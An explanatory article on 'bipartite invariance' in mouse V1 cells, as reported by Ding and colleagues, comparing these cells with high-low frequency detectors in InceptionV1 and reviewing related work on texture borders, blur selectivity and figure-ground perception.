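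The differences between the 20 images show which changes a cell tolerates. V1 has two classic types of cell, which differ in this respect. A simple cell responds to stripes only if the light and dark bands are in the right places, so its 20 images should look the same. A complex cell responds to the stripes wherever they fall. The standard model of a complex cell combines two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart:

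response = √(a² + b²)

Stripes at phase φ give a = A cos φ and b = A sin φ, so the response is A at every phase. Ding and colleagues tried their method on 60 simulated simple cells and 60 simulated complex cells. It produced nearly identical stripes for the simple cells and shifted stripes for the complex ones.

Many of the mouse cells combined the two behaviours. One part of the image stayed the same in all 20 versions, while the other showed different crops of a single texture, as if someone had moved a small window across patterned cloth. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance. A toy cell with eight pixels, p₁ to p₈, behaves in a similar way:

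output = max(0, F + V), where F = p₁ + p₂ − p₃ − p₄ and V = |p₅ − p₆ + p₇ − p₈|

| Fixed part | Texture part | F | V | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, −1, −1 | +1, −1, +1, −1 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| +1, +1, −1, −1 | −1, +1, −1, +1 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| +1, −1, −1, +1 | +1, −1, +1, −1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| −1, −1, +1, +1 | +1, −1, +1, −1 | −4 | 4 | 0 |

Moving the texture by one pixel does not change the response, but moving the coarse pattern by one pixel halves the response, and moving it by two eliminates the response.

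Two-part cells do not seem to be a separate type. Ding and colleagues measured the average distance d between a cell's 20 images and placed it on a scale from an ideal simple cell (0) to an ideal complex cell (1):

diversity index = (d − d of a simple cell) ÷ (d of a complex cell − d of a simple cell)

The mouse cells were spread continuously along this scale, without separate clusters.

### Tests in the mice

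On the second day, the researchers showed the generated images to the same mice and recorded from the same cells. The table gives the average measured responses. The two-part images combine the fixed part of the best image with random crops of a texture, and the whole-field textures fill the entire receptive field with these crops.

| Images | Response | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 20 varied images | 75 per cent | best image |
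| Best image with random changes | 55 per cent | varied images |
| Photograph patches similar to the best image | 63 per cent | varied images |
| Two-part images | 86 per cent | varied images |
| Whole-field textures | 31 per cent | varied images |
| Best image with the fixed part hidden | 74 per cent | best image |
| Best image with the texture part hidden | 33 per cent | best image |
| Two-part images with photograph patches in the fixed part | 55 per cent | two-part images |
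| Two-part images with another cell's texture | 74 per cent | two-part images |

The model had predicted 85 per cent for the varied images, so it slightly overestimated the cells' responses to them. The researchers showed two mice ten of the images for each cell, repeating each image 20 times. They estimate that a single varied image typically produced 64 to 73 per cent of the best response.

The images with random changes and the similar photograph patches were closer to the best image than any of the varied images were, but they excited the cells much less. The cells therefore tolerate particular changes, not all small ones. The mice's poor eyesight doesn't explain this tolerance, because a simple classifier could tell from the activity of all the recorded cells which of two varied images a mouse had seen, with a median accuracy of 80 per cent.

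The responses to two-part images and whole-field textures are the best evidence for the two-part description. If the cells tolerated shifts everywhere, whole-field textures should have excited them about as much as the varied images did. The two-part images excited them much more than the textures did, but produced only about 65 per cent of the response to the best image (86 per cent of 75 per cent). The description therefore captures much, but not all, of what excites these cells.

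Hiding one part at a time tests whether a cell responds to texture on one side and ignores the other. Feature visualisation could not rule this out for InceptionV1. Such a cell would respond just as strongly with the fixed part hidden. The mouse cells' response fell to 74 per cent, so the fixed part matters, but much less than the texture. The masks left some of the hidden part visible, so these figures probably underestimate the effect of both parts. Putting photograph patches in the fixed part reduced the response to 55 per cent. This percentage has a different baseline from the 74 per cent, but the larger drop hints that the wrong pattern may inhibit the cell.

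In nine of the 14 mice, Ding and colleagues chose cells that the model predicted would be more tolerant than most. In the other five, they chose at random from the reliable, well-predicted cells, which made up about 79 per cent of those recorded. They report that the findings held for this broader group.

The researchers also recorded 364 V1 cells in six mice with electrodes, to check that the calcium method had not mixed up the signals of neighbouring cells. Models of these cells gave similar values for both measures, diversity and tolerance confined to one part of the receptive field. But the more accurate models reused layers trained on the calcium recordings, so this check was not completely independent.

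### Do the two parts differ in frequency?

The evidence that the two parts differ in frequency comes from the model, because the tests in the mice show only that the cells treat the parts differently. For 1,200 randomly chosen cells from six mice, Ding and colleagues compared the frequencies in each cell's two-part images. They found that 76.5 per cent of the cells preferred a higher median frequency in the texture part than in the fixed part, while only 4.8 per cent showed the opposite.

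The search for these images smooths the gradient at every step, which suppresses fine detail. The smoothing is unlikely to explain the result, because it affects both parts equally. When simulated simple and complex cells went through the same procedure, the two parts differed only marginally in frequency.

The researchers then took the best image for each cell and replaced one part with each of 10,000 random photograph patches. For 79.1 per cent of cells, predicted responses tended to be weaker when the fixed part had higher frequencies, and for 64.8 per cent they tended to be stronger when the texture part did. But the median correlations were only −0.14 and 0.09, so frequency alone explains about 2 per cent and 1 per cent of the variation in a typical model cell's responses to these patches.

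The most direct test used 11,788 photographs of birds with hand-marked outlines. Ding and colleagues replaced the birds and their backgrounds with gratings, which kept the natural shapes of the boundaries but removed feathers and leaves. They made four sets of 2 million images and recorded which image most excited each model cell:

| Set that contained the cell's best image | Share of mouse cells in the model |
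|---|---|
| One grating throughout, with no boundary | 0.9 per cent |
| Bird and background differ in frequency | 39.2 per cent |
| Bird and background differ in stripe orientation | 21.6 per cent |
| Bird and background differ in both | 38.3 per cent |

Of the model cells, 99.1 per cent preferred an image with a boundary. The figure expected by chance is 75 per cent, because three of the four sets contain boundaries. By contrast, 83.3 per cent of the simulated simple cells and 75 per cent of the simulated complex cells preferred a single grating.

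The advantage of frequency over orientation is smaller. Two of the three boundary sets include a difference in frequency, so a random choice among them would include one 67 per cent of the time. The actual figure is 78 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for differences in orientation. The test also counts only the best image for each cell, so it doesn't show how large the margin was for frequency boundaries.

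The gratings had several controls that the two-sided patterns shown to InceptionV1 seem to have lacked. Their average brightness and contrast were equal, their phases varied, and a slight blur softened the seam between bird and background. But the broadest gratings repeated only every 58 degrees of the visual field, so a receptive field might contain just part of one wave, and brightness could still differ between the two parts of the image within it.

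The cells' texture parts lined up with the finer grating whether it filled the bird or the background, so in the model the cells respond to frequency rather than to the object. High-low frequency detectors behave similarly when they respond to the text of a watermark.

Using a convolutional network to show that mouse cells resemble units in convolutional networks risks circularity, because the model might have learned a preference for frequency boundaries that the real cells lack. This is less likely because the researchers trained the same kind of network on the simulated cells and it did not develop the preference, but those cells were much simpler than real ones. Showing the mice the bird-outline gratings would settle whether the real cells have the preference, and the inception loop already provides everything needed to do this.

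### How close is the parallel?

Ding and colleagues write that the cells they describe closely parallel the units in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, and suggest that brains and networks may share this way of detecting boundaries. If so, this would give the universality hypothesis some support from outside artificial networks.

| | Detectors in InceptionV1 | Two-part cells in mouse V1 |
|---|---|---|
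| Preferred pattern | fine on one side, coarse on the other | the same for about three quarters of cells, in the model |
| Tolerance to shifts | probably on both sides | mostly on the fine side |
| Boundaries without a change in frequency | poorly tested | a difference in orientation alone is best for about a fifth of cells, in the model |
| Directions | fifteen units cover the full circle | no comparable family described |
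| Inputs | HF-factor and LF-factor | unknown |
| Later use | mainly boundary detectors | unknown |
| Frequency of occurrence | 15 of 256 units in the layer | most of the cells tested, in the model |

The difference in tolerance suggests that the two systems compute different things. InceptionV1's LF-factor measures how much coarse content an area contains, largely regardless of the content's angle. The fixed part of a mouse cell requires a particular pattern in a particular place, so it behaves more like a simple cell. A mouse cell might therefore combine an ordinary edge or stripe detector with a texture detector next to it. Such a cell would respond to many frequency boundaries without comparing two measures of frequency.

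The fifteen detectors also make up only 6 per cent of mixed3a, whereas over three quarters of the mouse cells showed the frequency difference. But the criterion for the mouse cells was much looser, requiring only a statistically reliable difference between the two parts. Many more than fifteen units in mixed3a might meet it.

What counts as a fine pattern is also different for a mouse. In the bird test, one cycle of a high-frequency grating covered between 6 and 16 degrees, about the width of a fist at arm's length. Lens blur would have to spread each point over several degrees to remove such stripes, but in the earlier example of a bird in front of a hedge, it covers only about 1 degree. In a mouse's natural surroundings, these frequency boundaries are therefore more likely to come from differences in texture than from differences in focus.

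To find out whether the cortex has anything like the HF-factor and LF-factor, researchers would have to identify a cell's inputs. Ding and colleagues made some progress on this using MICrONS, a dataset that combines recordings from a mouse's visual cortex with an electron microscope map of the connections between its cells. In connected pairs, the receiving cell's diversity index exceeded the sending cell's by an average of 0.16. In pairs whose branches passed close to each other without connecting, the difference was 0.14. The slightly larger difference in connected pairs suggests that tolerance increases from one cell to the next, as it does between the layers of a network.

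The analysis covered 19 sending cells, which made 706 connected pairs with 570 receiving cells. That is about 1.2 known inputs per receiving cell, far too few to sort into groups. All the cells were excitatory, so the analysis could not show whether fine detail inhibits the coarse side. Ding and colleagues expect more complete maps to allow finer tests of how several inputs combine to produce a two-part cell.

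### Earlier work on texture borders

Neuroscientists had known for decades that some cells respond to borders without a difference in average brightness. They often used fine stripes, called the carrier, whose contrast rises and falls in broad bands, called the envelope. With a carrier frequency of 0.25 cycles per pixel and an envelope frequency of 0.025, the pattern is

[1 + cos(2π × 0.025x)] × cos(2π × 0.25x) = cos(2π × 0.25x) + ½ cos(2π × 0.275x) + ½ cos(2π × 0.225x)

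The right-hand side contains three high frequencies and nothing at 0.025. A linear filter tuned to the width of the broad bands therefore does not respond, even though people can easily see the bands.

Zhou and Baker proposed in *A Processing Stream in Mammalian Visual-Cortex Neurons for Non-Fourier Responses* (1993) that the cortex has a way of processing such patterns. They reported in *Spatial Properties of Envelope-Responsive Cells in Area-17 and Area-18 Neurons* (1996) that many cells in two areas of the cat's visual cortex respond to envelopes even when all the pattern's frequencies lie outside the cell's preferred range. *Encoding and estimation of first- and second-order binocular disparity in natural images* describes similar cat and monkey cells that respond to borders defined by either brightness or contrast. It considers them likely candidates for the filter–rectify–filter design,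 the sequence of steps that high-low frequency detectors use.

This interpretation holds only if the carrier is outside the cell's range, since a cell that responds to the fine stripes themselves needs no second stage. *Orientation-Cue Invariant Population Responses to Contrast-Modulated and Phase-Reversed Contour Stimuli* raises this objection for macaque monkeys. In that study, a model with small, oriented filters and no second stage predicted all the reported orientation-selective responses in V1 and the next area, V2. This result concerns population responses, so it does not show that every such cell lacks a second stage.

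A contrast envelope varies the strength of a texture, not its frequency. So even if the two-stage account is right, the cat experiments show only that brains may have the mechanisms needed for a high-low frequency detector. They don't show that brains use those mechanisms to compare frequencies.

### Blur in monkeys

Blur changes the frequency content of an image more directly. Oleskiw, Nowack and Pasupathy (2018), in *Joint coding of shape and blur in area V4*, recorded from 65 cells in V4, an intermediate area of the macaque visual system. They found shapes that excited each cell, then showed those shapes at up to nine levels of blur. Forty-two cells responded less as blur increased, but eleven, or about 17 per cent, responded most strongly at an intermediate level. The study prompted Entezari and Bair to look for blur-selective units in AlexNet.

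Blur also makes a shape larger and fainter, so the researchers tested each property separately. Changing the size by 10 per cent did not significantly alter the effect of blur in any of the 26 cells tested. They also compared blurred shapes with sharp shapes of the same average intensity. In 31 of 34 cells, responses to the two kinds of shape followed different patterns, although by a stricter count, contrast can't explain the preferences of 25 cells.

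A preference for blur is surprising because blurring never adds power at any frequency. Suppose a sharp shape has a power of 5 at middle frequencies and 4 at high ones, and blurring reduces these to 4 and 0. If a cell measured only middle frequencies, blurring would lower its response from 5 to 4. If high frequencies also inhibited the cell, blurring would raise its response from 5 − 4 = 1 to 4 − 0 = 4. Oleskiw and colleagues suggest such a subtraction in V1 as one possible explanation. Entezari and Bair inferred similar inhibition in AlexNet.

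However, Oleskiw and colleagues blurred whole shapes, so their experiment, like the one on AlexNet, could easily miss a cell that compares a sharp region with a blurred one. The two-sided patterns used on InceptionV1 would be a better way to look for such cells in V4.

### Figure and ground

People use spatial frequency to separate objects from background in a picture. Ding and colleagues cite a 1986 study of this effect by Klymenko and Weisstein and note that people often see the higher-frequency region as the object. This fits the optics of focus, since people usually look directly at an object and the background is often blurred.

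The effect requires the visual system to track which side is finer. A high-low frequency detector or a two-part cell could provide this information, but many of InceptionV1's boundary detectors respond much the same whichever side is finer. The cells responsible cannot be identified from perception alone. A person could also compare two large regions without any single cell that detects the border between them.

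Mice can also separate figures from their background by texture, according to behavioural studies that Ding and colleagues cite. Those studies emphasised differences in orientation or phase, so it is still unclear whether mice also use differences in frequency. A natural next experiment would be to train mice to find a finely striped shape on a coarsely striped background of equal brightness and contrast.

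### Replications and primates

Most of the support for two-part cells comes from one group of researchers. *Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding and eight co-authors, 2022) was an earlier version of the work, presented at a conference. For the 2026 paper, the group repeated the loop in three more mice, with images from a model first trained on films. The varied images produced 80 per cent of the best response, and the two-part images worked about as well. The repeat makes a chance result unlikely, but a test by a separate laboratory with its own recordings and models would be more independent.

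Ding and colleagues consider nonhuman primates an important comparison because primate V1 is organised differently from mouse V1 in some ways. But V1 may not be the best place to look in primates. According to *On sources to variabilities of simple cells in the primary visual cortex* (2025), recent results suggest that complex spatial features appear earlier in the visual pathway in mice than in primates.

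Evidence from later visual areas is consistent with this. *A Two-Stage Cascade Model of BOLD Responses in Human Visual Cortex* used brain scans and found that V2 and V3 prefer images in which contrast varies from place to place much more strongly than V1 does. Rowekamp and Sharpee (2017), in *Cross-orientation suppression in visual area V2*, analysed responses to natural stimuli and found that V2 cells tolerate small shifts and combine edges into textures or texture boundaries. An inception loop in primate V2 could show whether any of these cells prefer a boundary between high and low frequency, and whether they tolerate shifts on one side, like the mouse cells, or on both.
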